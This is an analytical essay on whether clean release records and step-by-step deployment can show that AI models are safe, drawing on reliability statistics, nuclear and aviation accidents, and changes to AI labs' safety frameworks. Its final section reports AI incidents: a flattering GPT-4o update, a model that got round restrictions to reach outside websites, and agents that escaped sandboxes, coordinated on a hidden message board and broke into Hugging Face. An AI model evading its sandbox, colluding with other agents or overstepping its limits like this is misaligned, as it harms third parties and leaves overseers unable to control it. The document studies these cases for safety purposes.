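Rochlin and colleagues note that civil air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, well away from the limits of what is possible. That distance makes an error more likely to be harmless and gives someone time to correct it. An AI developer could create a similar margin by having a person check each important action of a new model. The developer would learn less about what the model can do unsupervised, but a mistake would be less likely to cause an accident.

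The conditions apply to particular kinds of error, so one release can meet them for some uses and fail them for others. If a chatbot gives a cook the wrong oven temperature, the cook soon finds out and has only spoiled a dinner. If the same chatbot helps someone design a dangerous pathogen, the first sign may be an outbreak. A developer could release the model for cooking questions and learn from its mistakes, but would need evidence before release that the model cannot help design the pathogen, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who asked.

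## How much safety can a clean operating record prove?

An AI developer that has released fifty models without a catastrophe has some evidence that the fifty-first will be safe, and simple statistics can show how much. A clean record can rule out frequent failures fairly quickly, but ruling out rare failures takes an enormous record. Even a rare failure matters for a technology that could kill thousands of people at once.

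### The rule of three

Suppose that every release carries the same chance p of a catastrophe, and that the outcome of one release doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single release goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n releases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound:

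(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

By the exact binomial formula, fifty clean releases show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 5.8 per cent per release, or about one in 17. They do not rule out any smaller chance. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean releases, which would take some 575 years at one a week.

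The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The difficulty is that a record of this length looks much the same whether the risk is tiny or merely small:

| True chance of catastrophe per release | Chance that fifty releases all go well |
|---|---|
| 1 in 17 | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 61 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 per cent |

Bayesian statisticians instead start with a belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the results for someone who starts in complete ignorance. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. If n separate products in a series have all succeeded, the next has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. After fifty clean releases, the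 chance that the next one goes wrong is therefore 1/52, or about 2 per cent.

Starting from ignorance is pessimistic. The same formula gives the first product only a one-in-two chance of being safe, and hardly anyone thought the first chatbot was that dangerous. But a more favourable starting belief needs evidence that the clean record can't supply.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

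In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to prove by testing that an aircraft's control software had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

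Testers can also fix each fault as they find it, so the software improves during testing. Butler and Finelli used an earlier experiment to estimate how much this would help. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If it had kept improving at that pace, it would have met the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

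Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because common faults show up first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini examined, twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that in some large programs the next fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as better.

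These limits apply to tests before release as well as to experience after it, so they are as much a problem for the prove-first norm as for iterative deployment. Littlewood and Strigini describe how regulators responded. Aviation authorities concluded that they couldn't verify a numerical target for software errors, and relied on good engineering practice instead. British nuclear guidelines barred claims that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 failure-free tests could support. Plant designers then had to add separate protections rather than depend on one program being almost perfect.

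Redundant protections help only to the extent that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer can easily miss such shared failures. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would probably still not reveal it.

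### What driverless cars have added

The best-known use of the rule of three concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If some deaths occurred, as Kalra and Paddock expected, measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

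Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would have been enough. The same fleet could have driven that far in about ten weeks.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. It reports about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 it would have expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence, and Waymo could gather it only by operating. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, examined about 50 million Waymo miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study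 finds*.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over 271 million miles, the rule of three would put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a slightly higher national rate of 1.20 for 2024. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Although the Waymo was not to blame, counting that death raises the upper bound to about 1.7, well above the national rate.

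Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also show how an early record can make a system look safer than it is. When one company first tested driverless cars in San Francisco, it used areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in busy districts, where the baseline risk was over 30 per cent above average. Waymo now adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

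Waymo says that it judges readiness through a safety case, and it describes the crash data as a check after the fact.

### When a clean record justifies a little more

A company that starts with a few self-driving cars on quiet streets and expands as weeks pass without a crash seems to be acting sensibly, even though its mileage proves very little about their safety. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini found in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022) that this intuition is sound under certain conditions.

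In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, then assumes the least favourable values for everything else. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people can do honestly.

As a simplified example, suppose design checks and testing make engineers 90 per cent confident that a system will practically never fail, leaving a 10 per cent chance that it has an unknown flaw. The system then runs for 1,000 trials without a failure, and the engineers want to know the risk of failure in the next 1,000.

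If the flaw caused frequent failures, it would probably have shown itself already. If it caused extremely rare ones, the system would probably get through the next 1,000 trials as well. The most dangerous flaw lies in between, with a rate of very roughly one failure per 1,000 trials. Even if the engineers assume exactly that, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 trials is about 2.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone who starts from ignorance. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence and on how big the next step is:

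| Confidence, before operation, that the system will practically never fail | Highest risk in the next 100 trials | Highest risk in the next 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.04 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

Modest confidence in a system's safety and a clean initial operating record can together justify a small extension of its use, even when neither would justify unlimited use. Each clean extension supports another, which is an argument for gradual release.

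Before the first trial there is no operating record, so the risk of failure could be as high as the 10 per cent that the engineers couldn't rule out. They therefore have to choose a first stage in which they could tolerate a failure. If the failure they fear is a pandemic, a 10 per cent doubt should stop them from starting.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, that people keep using it the same way, and that somebody notices every failure. A driverless taxi comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, although its software changes. An AI model is further from meeting each of them.

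A new model may reset the record. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can build up trust through a series of small improvements if they leave each version in operation long enough to gather convincing statistics, but they add that there is no agreed measure of how similar two software products are. A developer that treats its new model as an update to the old one can count billions of past conversations as evidence, while one that treats it as a new system has to start from zero. The right count is probably somewhere in between, but the developer has no method for finding it and has an obvious reason to prefer the larger number.

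The users change as well. Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to cause a disaster, so their conversations are weak evidence about someone who is. An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, and may try thousands of versions before finding one. Once the attacker publishes it, others can copy it, and the failure rate can rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed. The equations treat each trial as a random draw from a stable pool of uses, and an attacker's attempts don't fit that assumption.

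Growth in use can cancel out the reassurance from a long record. Suppose a model has handled a billion conversations without a catastrophe. The rule of three puts the catastrophe rate below three in a billion. If the model handles ten billion conversations the following year, that bound allows up to thirty catastrophes. The size of the past record matters only relative to future use, which is why conservative Bayesian reasoning supports small extensions rather than sudden leaps.

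The strength of a clean record as evidence is proportional to the share of failures the developer hears about. If a developer hears about only one serious failure in ten, its 30,000 apparently clean trials count as only 3,000, which support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it would never hear about a certain kind of failure, for instance because the user hides it, a clean record of any length is no evidence that such failures are rare.

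### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

The same period of use can provide excellent evidence about one harm and almost none about another. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month and gives bad medical advice in one of every 10,000. That makes 10,000 cases a month, and reviewers who read a random sample of 100,000 conversations would find about ten. The developer could change the model and see within weeks whether the rate had fallen.

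If one conversation in ten billion gave somebody decisive help with a weapon, the developer would expect about one such case every eight years at the same level of use. There would be an 89 per cent chance of no such case in the first year, so the developer should expect a clean year whether or not the danger exists.

Frequent harms are sometimes evidence about rare ones. Minor and fatal car crashes share many causes, such as misjudging another driver's speed, so Waymo's fall in injuries is some reason to expect fewer deaths. Bad medical advice and help with a weapon have much less in common, so a developer that has halved its model's rate of wrong answers has learned little about whether the model would assist a poisoner. The developer would learn more from near misses of the same kind, such as dangerous requests that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. These are also rare,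 but they happen more often than the disaster.

### What the reactor record shows

Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a serious accident with probabilistic risk assessment, so they don't rely on clean records to estimate it. The calculated chance of core damage is usually between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which is enough for a rough check of these estimates.

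Large parts of the core melted in five of them: at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The comparison with the calculations depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three:

| Calculated rate of core damage | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more accidents | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
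| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 per cent | Below 0.001 per cent |

The record is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000 if Fukushima counts once, and hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000 however the meltdowns are counted. The last column overstates the evidence against the calculations because it treats the Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami knocked out power to all three reactors. But a rate calculated per reactor should include all three melted cores.

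Critics of the industry count more accidents. After Fukushima, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, included older and experimental reactors and partial fuel melting, and estimated roughly one accident per 1,300 reactor-years. Suvrat Raju, in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), concluded that the record rules out the industry's calculations with high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety standards between regions and periods.

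Defenders reply that the world total mixes dissimilar plants. Western regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's reactor design, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident. Both points are fair, and they resemble an AI developer's claim that its latest model is safer than earlier ones. But excluding the worst designs and the earliest years leaves fewer reactor-years, so the remaining record proves less. Many of the calculations had also left out or underestimated floods and earthquakes, so Fukushima exposed a gap in the method as well as in one plant's defences.

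A long quiet period can also mislead analysts. Using a method that gives more weight to recent years, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) found that Fukushima raised the estimated chance of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year about tenfold. The estimate had fallen during the quiet years after Chernobyl, and Fukushima reversed most of that decline.

American plants have operated for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core-damage accident. By the rule of three, that record rules out only accident rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. Confirming the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, a total the present fleet would reach in roughly another 270 years.

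## How can step-by-step release drift towards unsafe practice?

A long run without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, but the people responsible usually come to trust it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in aviation and medicine, have each explained how that trust can lead an organisation into an accident. In their cases, hardly anyone meant to take a reckless risk. AI developers have revised their safety rules several times, and some of the changes resemble the ones these researchers describe.

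### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes more than people will accept, or people lose control of the hazard and accidents happen. Within these boundaries there are many ways to do a job, and people keep trying small variations. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, so the variations tend to move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

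People notice the first two boundaries well before they cross them, because the accounts show a loss and the staff complain. They get no such warning as they approach the safety boundary. Defence in depth can hide it, because someone who skips one of several protections sees no effect while the others still work. Rasmussen concludes that layered protections tend to degrade where cost pressure dominates. The safety of one person's shortcut may also depend on which precautions people in another department have already dropped.

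Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Designers, cargo managers, passenger managers and schedulers had each made choices that suited their own part of the business, and none of them could see how the choices combined. He argues that preventing the final mistake in such a case only postpones the accident until something else sets it off.

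Safety campaigns can push back against the pressure, but only while they continue. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt and use it up. Rasmussen thought it more promising to find out where the boundary is and make it visible to the people working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. The simulation supports the logic of his account, but it can't show how often real companies drift.

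### Vaughan and the Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The design did not allow for any erosion of these seals, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and again after later flights.

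Vaughan called NASA's response the normalization of deviance, the process by which people come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she traced a cycle that NASA went through again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as a damaged seal.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
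4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

In each new cycle, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original expectation of no damage.

The pattern of damage also misled the engineers. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with erosion was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the cause. When damage exceeded the accepted range, they put it down to unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster.

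Before Challenger's last launch, some engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. NASA's launch reviews were meant to establish that a flight was safe, but here the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

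Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's view that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". NASA did ground the shuttle for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. It was less willing to disrupt its schedule, on which its funding partly depended, to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Reviewers at four levels checked each launch, but they relied on analysis from the same project groups that had already judged the erosion acceptable. The extra levels of review, like a plant's identical pumps, therefore gave less protection than they appeared to.

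NASA reorganised after the accident, but the new safety office never received the direct authority that the official inquiry had recommended. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff, and a run of successful missions revived the belief that shuttle flights were routine. Insulating foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had grown used to it. In 2003 a piece struck the wing of *Columbia*, and NASA lost the shuttle and another seven astronauts.

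### Dekker's drift into failure

Dekker calls this kind of decline "drift into failure" and traces it to scarcity and competition. He stresses that people judge each step against the one before it. His best-known case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The plane crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out for lack of grease. When the aircraft type was new, its maker recommended greasing the mechanism about every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline lengthened the interval in steps until it reached about 2,550 hours in 1996, an increase few engineers would have approved all at once.

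The same thing could happen to the testing of AI models. Suppose a developer tests its first model for 20 weeks, finds nothing alarming, and cuts the testing time by 15 per cent for each later release. The first cut is three weeks, and later ones are smaller, but after eight cuts the developer tests for about five and a half weeks.

Now suppose that the risk of a disaster is inversely proportional to the amount of testing, starting at 1 per cent for the first model. By the eighth cut, the risk has reached about 3.7 per cent. The chance that all eight releases after these cuts avoid disaster is still about five in six. The developer would most likely see eight successes in a row, each of which seemed to justify the next cut, even though the risk had nearly quadrupled.

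### The same pressures on AI releases

OpenAI's releases have been safe partly because its models were weak. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that, until then, the models' limitations had made the company confident that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. As with GPT-2, a good record with such models is little evidence of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI recognises that past deployments may not reveal harms that have never happened, yet it expects that most releases may need few safeguards or stress tests beyond those already in place for earlier models. This saves a lot of work if the next model resembles the last, but it could repeat NASA's mistake of starting each review from what the previous one had accepted.

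Tests can also become less useful over time. Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test can't measure any improvement beyond a perfect score. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company, concerned that Astra might have seen the problems in training, built a replacement from 20 newer flaws. That was sensible, but building new tests takes work, and a developer in a hurry could keep reporting the old one.

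A perfect safety score has a similar limit. OpenAI planted tempting targets in a simulated security exam to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. If Astra's successor also scores zero, the result won't show whether it is safer than Astra or only better at recognising the trap.

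Exceptions can turn into habits. Georgetown Law lists two launches in early 2025 that came before their safety reports. Each may have had a good explanation, but anyone planning a third such launch can point to two that caused no obvious harm.

In Rasmussen's account, competition also pushes a company towards a fixed safety boundary. Two leading AI developers have rules under which the boundary itself depends partly on what their rivals do.

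### How developers changed their rules

OpenAI published its first rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Anthropic revised its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports the new condition for pausing. OpenAI tightened its practice in August 2026, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

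| Change | Before | After | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on rivals, April 2025 | No provision for rivals | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival has already raised the risk, which limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| OpenAI on testing, April 2025 | Test whenever effective computing power more than doubles; hold safety drills at least yearly | Automated tests for every covered model, longer expert studies when needed; drills a low priority | More frequent releases; continuous attack testing as a replacement for drills |
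| Anthropic on pausing, February 2026 | Pause training if capabilities outgrow control | No pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor | The effect of one developer pausing alone |
| OpenAI on monitoring, August 2026 | Focus on internal use and the largest training runs | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for models as capable as Sol or more | A security breach by its own agents, and Astra's abilities |

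To use the clause on rivals, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats these conditions. The clause has some justification, because if an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI would mostly burden honest users. And because OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, the clause can't by itself start a race in which each company weakens its safeguards below the other's.

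A critic would focus on how OpenAI measures the increase in risk, because the rival has just raised the baseline. One careless company could lead all the careful ones to relax their safeguards until they are only slightly safer than it is. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent until a careless company's release raises it to 3 per cent. A second developer then relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.2 percentage points, which looks minor next to 3. If five developers do this in turn, each comparing its own step with the total so far, they add a full percentage point, which equals the original risk.

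The 2025 changes to testing are harder to judge. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time for safety tests. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum testing time, so OpenAI could shorten its tests without breaking its rules. OpenAI defends automated tests, checked by slower expert studies, as a way to keep up with more frequent releases.

OpenAI also weakened its 2023 promise that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators when they are available and it considers that a release warrants deeper testing. The 2023 version had also recommended safety drills, partly to test how the company would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Such drills are a clear example of the counter-pressure Rasmussen had in mind, and OpenAI gave them up as its releases became more frequent.

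Mowshowitz criticises the framework on different grounds in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He objects that it covers only specific, measurable threats, and that OpenAI expects ordinary layers of protection to be enough for very capable models. If he is right, a developer could follow the framework closely while its risk grew in areas the framework doesn't cover.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that pauses alone to put safety measures in place may lose its influence over the field without making other developers any safer. Anthropic's defenders could add that a promise the company would probably break gives the public false reassurance. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when the company is most tempted to continue. The new condition removes the pledge in that situation. The AI publication Transformer headlined its article on the change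 "The end of voluntary pauses".

By contrast, OpenAI became more cautious in August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest capability threshold in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. The company also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its cyber abilities.

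Under the new monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to continue, unlike on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff under pressure to cut spending may well ask to reduce this large cost.

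A critic could point out that OpenAI tightened its rules only after its agents had broken into another company. It also departed from its 2025 framework, which required it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It halted only part of the work on Astra. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described the update as forthcoming. Two weeks later it classified Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

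A more sympathetic reader would say that OpenAI had specified the safeguards, but in new internal requirements instead of a revised framework. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### The case for changing the rules

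OpenAI wrote its first framework before any of its models came near the dangers it described. It called the framework's risk levels speculative and said that research would refine them. A company that never changed such rules would be ignoring what it had learned. Rasmussen offers some support for this view. He thought that detailed top-down rules work badly when technology changes quickly, and that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin that people quietly erode.

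The 2025 version was also stricter in places. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. Astra broke into a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system during expert tests, which would not obviously have satisfied the older wording. (An alternative route to the Critical level, based on carrying out whole attacks, stayed the same.)

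OpenAI also stopped measuring safety by rerunning its capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in these tests until someone finds a way around the refusals, so OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately.

Evidence can also justify loosening a rule, as it did with recombinant DNA research, where the change rested on direct tests of the hazard. The reasons for OpenAI's clause on rivals and for Anthropic's change were mainly about competitors. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own model safer, though it may mean that a strict rule protects fewer people than it used to.

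The wording of a rule doesn't show whether staff follow it or whether the tests behind it are any good. NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures and took this as a sign that they had done everything possible for safety. The new safety office looked like an improvement on paper, but it lacked the authority to improve safety in practice. Warnings at SL-1 also led to written responses, but the reactor kept running. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders recommends changes to the framework, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The published text doesn't show how often the group's advice is followed.

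### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Accident researchers usually work backwards from an accident, which makes the warnings easy to find. Vaughan notes that unexpected problems turned up on many parts of the shuttle on every mission, and nobody had singled out the seals as the ones that would kill the crew. She adds that after *Columbia*, people overlooked the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms had probably prevented. Rasmussen warns that since workers almost never follow procedures exactly, an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule.

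This creates the reverse of the selection problem in the Berkeley studies, which chose organisations that already seemed to be succeeding. If 100 companies gradually relax a precaution and five of them have a serious accident, investigators will find drift in all five and may conclude that it caused the accidents. They are unlikely to visit the other 95, some of which were lucky and some of which didn't need the precaution.

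But some of the evidence was available at the time. NASA's engineers knew in 1981 that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and Alaska Airlines could have compared its greasing interval with the original one at any time. Such comparisons would have shown how far each organisation had moved from its first standard, though not whether the new practice was dangerous. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks in the same way, without waiting for an accident.

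## What have AI releases taught developers so far?

Changes to a developer's rules are public, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account of how its models behaved. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such accounts, some within days of discovering a failure. In two cases, users found a fault that tests had missed. Most of the other cases began during training or testing, and in several of them the models broke into computers belonging to third parties.

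### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its default model was GPT-4o. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

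OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

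The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests and done well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version so the developer can compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The company trusted the good test results over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

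The fault was common, but OpenAI's trial missed it because users tended to like the answers. A trial ten times as large would have produced the same wrong result and made the company more confident in it.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring and many complaints from users, its staff could see what was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a full explanation on 2 May. It added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fault came back, because flattery is a matter of degree and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

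### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's strongest example of learning from use is a model that it never released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed limited use inside the company and monitored what the model did.

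Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, staff told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside websites, then posted the results publicly because the contest's instructions asked for that. On another problem, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and openly described how it was getting around a security check.

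OpenAI's tests, designed for models that work for shorter periods, had not revealed this behaviour. Many of the company's safeguards checked actions one at a time, so a series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

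Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computers for no good reason, which others might have rated as more severe.

Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The sequence of few users, close monitoring, a pause, a repair and a check fits the theory well. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff found that agents in its own tests had broken into another company.

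### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task step by step, using tools. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had tested these in advance and thought they were sound. The order of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

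1. **12 May.** An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service.
2. **Late May.** An OpenAI team sees an agent using the service as a message board, and notices agents reaching the internet without permission.
3. **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue.
4. **4 to 8 July.** Heavy agent activity crashes the service. Staff rebuild it, which wipes the messages, and the tests resume. By 8 July agents have set up a new message board.
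5. **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face.
6. **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who is responsible.
7. **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
8. **19 to 21 July.** An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to its own agents. It finds the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announces it the next day.

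The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The people who led the repair in early July did not grasp the importance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. They fixed a security fault but did not change the agents' behaviour. As at SL-1, nobody connected the warnings in time.

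OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The tests also left out safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

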